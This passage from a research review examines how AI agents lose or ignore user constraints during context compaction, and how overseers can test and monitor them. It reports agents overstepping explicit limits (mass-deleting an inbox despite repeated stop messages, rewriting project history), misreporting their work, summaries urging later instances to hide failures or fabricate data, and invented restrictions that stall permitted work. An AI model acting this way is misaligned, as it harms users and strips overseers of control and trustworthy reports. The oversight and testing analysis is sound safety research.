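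When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to keep every constraint, retention in chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. The original instructions were therefore part of the problem, but both models still lost most of the constraints. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used already included a request for constraints that should persist. These results are hard to explain by supposing that the summariser's only goal is to finish the task, so that keeping a rule has no value. That would be another gap in payoffs, like the one between the hazard agent and its overseer, and asking for the rules should then close most of it.

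Lack of space doesn't explain this either. One of Chen's rules takes about 47 tokens, which would fit easily into a 600-token summary. The models in Wang and colleagues' tests wrote summaries of about that length whether the record was 10,000 or 100,000 tokens long, though nobody had told them to stop there. If they weighed the value of each detail against the space it took, they should have written more when there was more worth keeping.

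The effect of position is also hard to reconcile with the theory. An instruction for the whole session is equally valuable wherever the user states it, and Shannon's cost does not depend on where it appears. The models seem more likely to have trouble finding or using what is far back in a long text than to be making a reasonable guess that old instructions have lapsed. Adding the words "For the rest of this session", which should discourage that guess, raised retention only from 24% to 36% in the tool-use records.

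Chen's comparison of GLM and DeepSeek shows that summarisers also lose very different amounts of information under the same conditions. A simpler explanation than rational inattention is that some models write better summaries. The theory could describe the difference by giving each model its own penalty for using attention, but without a test that varies the stakes, that would only restate the difference.

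Summaries can be far from optimal. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be about whether an item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to guesswork. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, made far fewer errors at the same size. Few people would summarise a list like that in prose, but *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) found that the method of compression makes a large difference on ordinary agent tasks too. With the record compressed fivefold by summarising the facts the agent had observed, the agent completed 83% of tasks, about as many as with the full record. With old turns dropped to reach the same size, the agent completed fewer tasks and looked things up about three times as often.

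The theory works best for choices that an agent has had many chances to learn from. Most summarisers have had little such practice, though this is starting to change. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to decide when to compact and what to write, and rewards it for completing the task. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a reward for the whole task is a noisy measure of any single summary, because so much happens afterwards. The more serious problem is that the reward doesn't penalise breaking a rule if the task still succeeds. *AutoCompact* always keeps the original task text, so a rule stated there isn't lost. But if a user adds such a rule halfway through, better training could make the agent leave it out of summaries more consistently.

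## Records of agents in real use

Researchers designed most of the tests described so far to give an agent something to miss. Logs of ordinary work give a better idea of how often agents miss things in practice, but it is usually harder to tell from them why. Most of these logs come from programmers, some of whom publish logs of their sessions with coding agents.

### Constraints in real coding sessions

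SWE-chat is a public collection of sessions with agents in real use. Salle and colleagues studied 44 of these sessions in which the scaffold had compacted the record into a summary at least once. A language model listed 269 constraints that users had stated before the compaction and that still applied, then checked whether the next summary kept each one. It judged that the summaries kept 81% of the constraints.

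Summaries nearly always kept feature requirements, which describe what to build. They lost process instructions and scope exclusions far more often. Process instructions cover how the agent should work, such as pausing for review between phases, and scope exclusions cover what it should leave alone. The last two columns of the table count only constraints that came up again after the compaction.

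| Kind of constraint | Lost from the summary | Broken after being lost | Broken after being kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirements | 6.2% | none came up | 10 of 45 |
| Process instructions | 35.9% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
| Scope exclusions | 36.8% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| All, including other kinds | 19% | 7 of 24 | 26 of 137 |

This is nearly the opposite of what would help the agent most, because feature requirements are the ones it can often recover from its own files.

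Agents broke 29% of the lost constraints that came up again and 19% of the kept ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.28). The gap is widest for process instructions, but only seven lost process instructions came up again. Half of all lost constraints never came up again. Of the 33 constraints that agents broke, 26 were still in the summary, so better summaries could have prevented at most seven of these violations. The analysis doesn't measure harm to the user, which may have ranged from a moment's irritation to the loss of a day's work.

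### Why field and laboratory rates differ

In controlled tests by Wang and colleagues, compaction kept only 17% of constraints on average. They also tested constraints written by real people, which they found by searching GitHub issues (the bug reports and requests that programmers post about a project) for phrases such as "do not" and "out of scope". In one issue, the writer says to ignore certain error messages. They paired the 126 constraints they found with records of agents working on those issues. Each record was about 104,000 tokens long, and no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. This set, called SWE-Natural, is only partly a field record, because the researchers compacted the records themselves afterwards.

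Summaries still kept more of the real constraints (25% on average) than of the planted ones (9%), with the same four combinations of model and prompt and records of about the same length. One reason is that agents sometimes repeat a real constraint while they work. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the real constraints and almost none of the planted ones.

The kind of constraint explains some of the large gap between 25% and 81%. Over a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, whereas the search for SWE-Natural favoured prohibitions. But even process instructions and scope exclusions survived about 64% of the time in SWE-chat.

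The summariser probably matters more. The SWE-chat sessions ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while open-weight models wrote the summaries for SWE-Natural. On ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept about 83% of the rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's lost nearly all of them. So a good summariser can match the SWE-chat rate even on prohibitions that the user states only once.

The two teams also judged survival differently. In the SWE-chat analysis, a constraint survives if the summary states or "clearly implies" it. Wang and colleagues told their judge to be strict and look for a stated instruction. So if a summary mentions a finished warning message, the requirement to build one might survive under the first standard but not the second. Even with the same wording, a second judge from another company found a SWE-chat loss of 24.5% instead of 19%.

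The effects of position and length are harder to estimate. SWE-chat users could add a constraint at any point, while everything the user wrote in SWE-Natural came at the start. Late constraints survive more often in controlled tests, so position may have helped constraints survive in SWE-chat. Length probably had the opposite effect. Coding tools usually wait until the context window is nearly full before summarising, so the SWE-chat records may well have been longer. Running the same summariser and judge on both sets would show how much of the gap remains.

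The 81% also covers only one compaction. If each later compaction kept 81% of the remaining constraints, about a third would survive five. The real figure could be higher, because the constraints that survive the first summary may be the easiest to keep.

### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for failures of every kind, whether or not the scaffold had compacted anything. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including sessions from SWE-chat, for places where a developer had corrected the agent or objected to what it did. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 38% of them the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and one turned a minimal database change into a full migration.

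The model also assigned causes to each episode, and three of them roughly match the three ways an agent can have a blind spot:

| Cause | Share of episodes | Kind of blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Acted before gathering enough information | 11.1% | Failure to acquire |
| Didn't carry earlier context forward | 4.3% | Failure to retain |
| Didn't follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.5% | Failure to act |

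In another 27% of episodes, the log didn't reveal the cause.

These figures suggest that forgetting is a small part of the problem, which fits the SWE-chat result that most broken constraints were still in the summary. But they may understate its share, because an instruction visible in the chat log may no longer have been in the model's context. Most sessions were also short, with a median of three to five user messages, so many probably never reached a compaction. The causes are also hard to judge, and two human annotators agreed on them only 65% of the time.

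In a few episodes, the agent followed its assumptions instead of what the developer had said. For example, some agents refused to use an available model because their knowledge of models was out of date. This looks like a wrong prior, except that the agent had already received the information that should have corrected it.

In 90.5% of the failure episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Tang and colleagues found 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

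The low rate of damage depends partly on developers watching closely, which they would not be doing if an agent worked overnight. In 91% of cases where the log showed a fix, the agent made it only after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted.

The sessions end in April 2026, so they don't include the latest models. Over the previous 14 months, failures per user message fell, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them.

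### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an OpenClaw agent had been deleting her emails. This is the best-known case of an agent ignoring a limit, and it prompted Wang and colleagues' inbox simulation. According to the posts, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot shows that it carried on while she told it to stop three times in three minutes. She finally ran to the computer to shut it down.

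Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quoted messages in which the agent said it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails".

Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Her explanation is plausible, since Wang and colleagues reproduced much the same failure. But it relies on Yue's own account, and TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what had happened to the inbox.

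One commenter suggested another possible cause, that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find, but might have missed something and hadn't yet worked that part out.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This answer conflicts with the compaction explanation, but it is weak evidence either way, because her question had just repeated the rule and a language model can easily agree that it remembers something the user has just told it.

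Losing the original instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. The model may not have received those messages while its commands were running, or it may have received them and continued. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers pointed out that OpenClaw is programmed to halt when a user sends "stop" on its own. All of Yue's messages included other words. The screenshot shows only the chat, so an investigator would need the summary and a log of exactly what the model received to find out what went wrong.

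The Daily Star also cites a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unwanted messages after Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave it access to his iMessage. This case is less informative about blind spots, because the account mentions no instruction or warning that the agent could have missed.

### Misses that leave no record

The deletion is now *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms and near misses. Such lists can show that a failure happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar sessions went well or how many failures went unreported. Yue's job also made the incident newsworthy, and her post had drawn close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026). If someone less prominent had lost an inbox in the same way, it might not have been reported publicly.

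The coding logs have a similar gap, because Tang and colleagues counted only failures that a developer objected to in the chat. They missed any that the developer fixed quietly or never noticed. Developers are more likely to complain about a broken instruction than about a small bug they can fix themselves, which may inflate the share of constraint violations. The developers also chose to log and publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

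In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked what agents had produced rather than relying on complaints. They collected 621 versions of the files in which developers write standing instructions for coding agents, and 6,541 sets of code changes that agents had made, then used scripts to test whether the changes complied. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions tested applied to only one set of changes, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

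Many instructions can't be checked this way. If a developer tells an agent to run a linter, a program that looks for common mistakes in code, the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it. Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8% of the clear, actionable instructions but only 2.9% of those that Voria and colleagues classed as checkable. Process instructions are among the hardest to check afterwards, and they are among the constraints that summaries lose most often.

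Asking the agent whether it complied may not help. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that tests had passed when they hadn't. In over a quarter of those, it had also violated an explicit constraint. These figures include only the false reports that developers caught, since a developer who believed one would have had no reason to object.

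## How overseers can find and change what an agent ignores

Complaints and logs reveal only the failures that somebody noticed. To find the rest, an overseer has to test for them. The right test depends on where the agent loses the signal.

### Finding the step that fails

An agent responds to a warning only if it acquires the warning, still has it when the time comes, and then acts on it. The probability of a response is therefore

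P(acquires) × P(retains, if acquired) × P(acts, if retained).

If each factor is 90%, the agent responds 73% of the time. A test that records only the final action would show the 73% but not what to fix.

To measure acquisition, the overseer needs a log of everything the agent opened, listed or measured. The scaffold or the server should write this log, because agents sometimes misreport their own work. The log should also include the exact text the model received at each step. Without that text, nobody can tell whether the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails received her messages telling it to stop.

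Retention is easier to check, because the overseer can compare a summary with the record it replaced. Language models can do much of this comparison. In a blind check of 50 summaries, a human agreed every time with the model Wang and colleagues used as a judge. But overseers should first test a judge on cases with known answers. When Chen had three models judge the same summaries, one labelled every rule as dropped.

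A rule can also survive in a summary and have little effect. Wang and colleagues therefore measure what they call effective retention:

(compliance after compaction − compliance with no rule) / (compliance with the rule restated − compliance with no rule).

For gpt-oss on tool-use records, with the better of two summary prompts, these three compliance rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%. Effective retention was therefore 28%, although 36% of the summaries contained the rule. Compliance also depended on the form of the test. On six of the constraints, under the other prompt, the model complied 49% of the time after compaction when it chose between two written answers, but 32% when it could write freely and call tools.

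An overseer can test whether an agent acts on the information it has by planting a signal in its context and watching how it responds. Researchers have done this with finished solutions and with hazards. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, isolates the effect of a single statement by replaying the same moment. The researcher saves the environment when compaction happens, replaces the relevant sentences of the summary with neutral filler, and reruns the agent from that point. As a control, a second replay edits some unrelated sentences instead. In one set of runs, removing false approvals raised the number in which the agent asked for confirmation from 2 to 27 out of 60, but editing an unrelated sentence also raised it, to 6.

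### Won't look or can't see

An agent may miss hazards because it can't detect them or because detecting them isn't worth the attention. Overseers can vary the stakes to help tell which is the case.

In the hazard example, the agent with κ = 2 misses 26% of hazards when the penalty for each miss is 10. If the penalty doubles to 20, the choice rule predicts that the agent will miss only 0.17%, while its needless stops will rise from 1.1% to 1.6%. An agent that can't tell hazardous cases from safe ones could catch that many hazards only by stopping nearly every time. The overseer should therefore count needless stops as well as misses. If misses fall and needless stops hardly change, the agent could already tell hazardous cases from safe ones before the penalty rose.

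With a language model, the overseer has to raise the stakes without revealing the hazard. Calling the same folder "scratch" in one version and "production" in another might do this, whereas "be careful, some files can't be replaced" would reveal it. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, it may not notice the hazard, or it may not understand the stakes or care about them. The overseer can then tell the agent about the hazard outright. If the agent stops, it was missing that information, and otherwise it has some other problem.

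### Looking inside the model

An overseer with access to a model's internal states can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from those states whether a hazard is present. If the probe succeeds on runs where the agent went ahead anyway, the information reached the model and the failure happened after that. Probing would be a good way to check whether the internal summary of an agent trained to use few bits still contains warnings that never affected its reward.

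Probes measure what information is available to a model, which isn't the same as attention in Sims's sense, because a model can represent a hazard without it ever affecting an action. To check whether the model uses the information, researchers can alter its internal state in the direction the probe found and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If a probe fails to find a hazard, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, since the representation may be too complicated for a small classifier to detect. A probe trained on obvious hazards may also fail to recognise subtle ones, so it could miss the same hazards as the agent.

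### How many trials it takes

Suppose an agent faces 300 hazards and misses none. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of missing none is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once m exceeds about 1%. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 1%. In general, when an agent misses none, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of hazards, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 hazards.

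These are counts of hazards, not episodes. If a hazard occurs in 0.1% of ordinary episodes, an agent will need about 300,000 episodes to encounter it 300 times, so overseers plant hazards. They also need to include harmless versions of the same tasks, because otherwise an agent that always stops will get a perfect score.

The trials must also be independent. The 100 sessions in the inbox experiment, for example, came from only 20 summaries. If all 20 had kept the user's constraint, the true rate of loss could still have been as high as 14%.

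Planting hazards often can create a different problem, because an agent that adapts to how common they are will pay more attention during the test than afterwards. For the agent at κ = 2 with the original penalty of 10, the choice rule gives:

| Episodes with a hazard | Hazards missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 17% |
| 1% | 26% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% |

If an overseer plants hazards in one of every ten episodes, the agent would catch 98% of them, but the same agent catches none once it has adjusted to hazards appearing in only one of every thousand.

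This matters more when the agent can adjust, either because the planted hazards are part of its training or because it carries memories from one job to the next. A model with fixed weights that starts each episode afresh can't learn the hazard rate from the test, although it might recognise that it is being tested.

It may be better to keep hazards rare in training and penalise misses heavily. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 cuts the optimal agent's misses from 100% to 1.8%. But an agent needs many episodes to learn from hazards that rare. A designer could start with frequent hazards and make them rarer in stages, retesting the agent at each stage.

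### Changing payoffs, price or prior

The theory suggests several ways to make an agent more attentive. The table compares three of them for the hazard agent, starting from κ = 2 with a true hazard rate of 1%.

| Change | Hazards missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 1.1% |
| Penalty for a miss doubled | 0.17% | 1.6% |
| Price of attention halved | 0.28% | 0.59% |
| Agent thinks hazards are ten times as common | 2.0% | 17% |

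Raising the penalty works well here, but someone has to detect the harm before penalising it, and a grader that checks only whether the task succeeded won't detect it. The pneumonia network is also a reason to raise the penalty for misses without lowering the weight on everything else.

Reducing an agent's penalty for gathering information helps only where the designer controls that penalty. Developers who penalise long reasoning could exempt the steps that matter for safety, such as listing a folder before emptying it, or could train on examples that are both shorter and safer. But if gathering information takes up a user's time, reducing the agent's penalty just leaves the user with the burden.

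Changing the prior is the crudest of the three. An agent that expects hazards everywhere catches most of them, but it also stops in a sixth of safe cases, and a user interrupted that often may start approving everything without reading it. The effect also may not last, because an agent that keeps learning will find out that hazards are rarer than it was told.

### When withholding information helps

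An overseer can also change what information the agent receives. Withholding some information can help when there are several issues to learn about, because the agent might otherwise focus on the wrong one. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) shows this in a model where the person supplying the information wants the agent to decide well but doesn't take the agent's effort into account. In that model, extra information is guaranteed to be harmless only when there is a single issue, such as whether a hazard is present.

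A follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), works through the case of a teacher and a student. The correct answer to each exam question is true (1), uncertain (0) or false (−1). The student can give any number in between and loses the square of the error. Attention costs κ times the squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after learning. (This isn't Shannon's cost, so these values of κ aren't comparable with those in the hazard example.) The student bothers to tell two messages apart only if

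(difference between the best answers)² ≥ κ × (squared distance between the beliefs).

If the messages leave no doubt, the squared distance between any two beliefs is 2. True and false call for answers that differ by 2, so telling them apart is worthwhile up to κ = 2. True and uncertain call for answers that differ by 1, so telling them apart is worthwhile only up to κ = ½.

Suppose the three answers are equally likely and κ = 0.7. If the teacher discloses everything, the student learns only which way each answer leans, replies ⅔ or −⅔ to every question, and has an average squared error of 0.22. Now suppose the teacher labels about 14% of both the true and the false items "uncertain". The label then means "probably uncertain". That belief is closer to the other two, so telling it apart from them takes less attention, but the best reply to it is still 0. The student attends to all three labels,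 and the average squared error falls to 0.09.

As κ, the difficulty of paying attention, rises, the teacher mislabels more true or false items as uncertain. Above κ = 6/7, the teacher does better by presenting the uncertain items as true or false instead. Above κ = 2, the student learns nothing, whatever the teacher does.

This is an awkward tool for safety. At κ = 0.7, all the remaining mistakes fall on true or false items that the teacher labelled uncertain. The equivalent for an agent would be a filter that sometimes marks a real emergency as routine so that the agent keeps reading the rest. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes a related model in which the sender and receiver want the same thing. The sender still does best to withhold information about extreme states, where the right action matters most, and to disclose everything about intermediate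 ones. An overseer therefore can't assume that the filter with the best average result reports emergencies accurately.

Both results are theoretical and assume an agent that allocates its attention optimally. Removing clutter from an agent's context may well help, but the overseer should test the agent with the filtered context separately on rare and severe cases, because average performance could improve even as performance on those cases gets worse.

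### Keeping rules out of the summary

A more direct remedy for rules that disappear in compaction is to keep the summariser from handling them at all. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the scaffold stores the rules in a separate buffer, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still in force. With pinning, violations after compaction fell from 30% to zero across seven models. The pinned text took about 47 tokens. Each model had 27 episodes, and zero violations in 189 trials puts the true rate below about 1.6%.

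Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Chen also asked three models to do things the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. They completed 99% of these tasks with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in the ordinary context. Putting the rules in the system message worked just as well against compaction, but only someone who controls the system message can do this. Prompting the model to treat outside text as untrusted made no difference (43% violations with the prompt and 40% without), because the prompt can't restore a rule that the summary has deleted.

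Pinning can't protect an understanding that nobody has put into words. It also works less well when text in the conversation falsely claims that the operator has withdrawn the rule. In that case, agents broke pinned rules in 17% of episodes, or 10% when the pinned text stated that nothing in the conversation could override it. Chen concludes that a complete fix needs to let operators change rules through a channel separate from the text the model reads.

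The system also has to detect when a user states a rule. Wang and colleagues used a second, smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message as it arrives for any instruction that would still apply several turns later, even to an unrelated question. The model adds any such instruction to a list, and the scaffold attaches the list to every summary.

| Type of record | In the summary alone | In the extractor's list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance with the list |
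|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Simply asking the summariser to keep every constraint never raised retention in chats above 40%. The extractor is also fast because it skips everything the agent and its tools produce. It processed 100,000-token records in times ranging from 0.03 seconds for a research task with one user message to 13 seconds for a chat with hundreds.

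The extractor is weakest at catching limits on the agent's actions, such as waiting for approval, which matter most for safety. It caught 88% of these limits, and only 83% of those in chats, compared with 97% of preferences, such as using metric units. It also can't find a rule that arrives in a document or a tool's output. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor only adds to the list, so a rule that the user later lifts could stay there indefinitely.

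Keeping a rule in context doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it, as the inbox experiment showed. For actions that are hard to undo, a scaffold that blocks unapproved commands would be safer than any reminder.

### When summaries invent rules

A summary can also contain rules that nobody gave. Chu gave small open-weight models simulated office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger, kept outside the model, of which actions the agent could take and which needed approval, so Chu could check every claim in a summary against the ledger.

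On tasks held back for testing, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that the ledger didn't support. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. These figures may be too low, since the two AI readers that confirmed the errors saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Inventions also seem harder to judge than omissions. When Chu labelled 60 of the items by hand, Chu's labels matched the AI labels on 78% and identified more unsupported statements.

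Many of the false restrictions had an understandable origin. In one task, the agent was free to publish release notes, but it asked for approval to publish to the wrong place and the system rejected the request. The summary then included an instruction for the next instance to get explicit approval before publishing anything. Many of the false permissions arose when somebody withdrew an approval and the summary left out the withdrawal.

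The false permissions did more harm than the false restrictions. Across two sets of replays, agents took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs with the original summary and in 7 after Chu replaced the false statements with filler. Chu pooled these sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. In the test Chu had planned in advance, removing the false restriction reduced the runs with a confirmation request only from 126 to 119 of 148, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). One of two later tests found a significant drop, but it was fragile.

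Changing one sentence of the system prompt prevented most of the invented restrictions. The original prompt told the agent "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced this with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or in the user's request need approval. On the held-back tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before (in 2,199 of 3,840 episodes, compared with 2,205). This doesn't show that the old wording caused the invented restrictions, because the new sentence also adds a rule. That rule was accurate in these tasks because the rules or the request named every approval the agent needed. In an office with unwritten rules, the new sentence could stop the agent from asking when it should.

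A scaffold could also attach the true list of permissions to each summary. When Chu tried this, agents finished far more tasks (102 of 148 runs instead of 32), but rule violations rose from 8 runs to 16. When Chu planted a false approval, attaching the list reduced unauthorised actions only from 53 to 42 of 142 runs. Pinning has the same weakness, because the context can contain both a correct rule and a false permission, and the agent has to choose between them. An audit of summaries should therefore check what was added as well as what was lost.

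The problem isn't limited to small models, though larger ones may behave differently. Chu cites reports from OpenAI that summaries written during training sometimes included instructions for the next instance to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

### The overseer's own attention

All these checks take up somebody's time. Mu and colleagues applied rational inattention to the person in charge, using simulated managers and employees. The manager decides how pay depends on output and maximises

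profit − λ × mutual information between pay and output,

where λ is the manager's price of attention. As λ rises, pay depends less on output and profit falls. Employees can end up better off, at least over some range. The manager also has less reason to watch employees whose effort hardly responds to pay, since watching them changes little.

What the manager neglects also affects how employees behave. In a longer simulation with four employees, the manager saw hours and total output automatically but had to use attention to learn each person's output or effort. When the manager neglected individual output, the pay gaps between more and less able employees narrowed. Neglecting effort led employees to work harder for almost nothing in return, because extra effort raises output per hour and makes a person look more able. An AI agent trained on an overseer's ratings could have a similar incentive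 to put its effort into whatever the overseer sees. That would be harmless if the overseer sees the right things, but it gives the agent no reason to be careful with anything else.

Overseers can stretch their attention by screening many cases cheaply and examining a few closely. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) derives a limit on what this can achieve. If the overseer screens K records and verifies B of them, the information gained is at most about

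I × B × (p + 0.59 √(JK/B)).

Here I is the information in one useful record, p is the share of records that are useful, and J is how many bits a screening score reveals about whether a record is useful. The part in parentheses is the hit rate. Suppose an overseer has time to read 100 of 10,000 agent runs, and 1% of the runs contain something worth finding. Reading at random would find one. A very weak screen, with J = 0.001, could raise that to at most about 20.

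The formula suggests that screening ten times as many runs could roughly triple the benefit of the screen, but in practice the gain is often smaller. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the best 1 in 1,000 is only about a quarter higher than that of the best 1 in 100. Screening more runs helps mainly when a few of them stand out sharply. Runs with blind spots may not stand out, because an agent that never noticed a warning leaves an ordinary-looking log. If nothing in the log hints at the failure, J is zero and screening works no better than choosing logs at random.

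Field evidence suggests that even reading what an agent did is hard. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology lab that tests coding agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across flies. An agent produced figures within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. When the team reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

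Full logs don't solve this, because few people have time to read them. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour, so reviewing 300 such runs would take about 150 hours. Adding sources can make the problem worse. Persson (2013), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models competing suppliers of information and finds that they can overload a decision-maker, who ends up knowing less. A team of agents that all report to one person could have the same effect.

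Passi and Singh recommend giving reviewers a few well-chosen cues instead. The lab's lead researcher plots the movement of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks, and can see at a glance if the analysis has gone badly wrong. But a cue won't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that overlooks this when moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look right.

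They also argue that companies rely on users as the safety mechanism without equipping them for the job. A pause button is little use to users who can't tell when to press it. They want developers to build better cues and controls, and organisations to give reviewers time, training, authority and access to the records.

A more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, they add, because people relax when little goes wrong. The hazard example gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a reviewer has the same payoffs as the agent in that example, at κ = 2, and the hazard is now a mistake in the AI agent's work. If the AI agent makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 runs, the reviewer misses 2.6 of them on average. If it improves until it makes only one, the reviewer stops looking and misses it. The agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the number that go undetected falls only by a factor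 of 2.6. Planting nine known mistakes among each 1,000 runs would bring the reviewer's catch rate back to 74%, as long as the planted mistakes look like real ones and missing them matters just as much to the reviewer.
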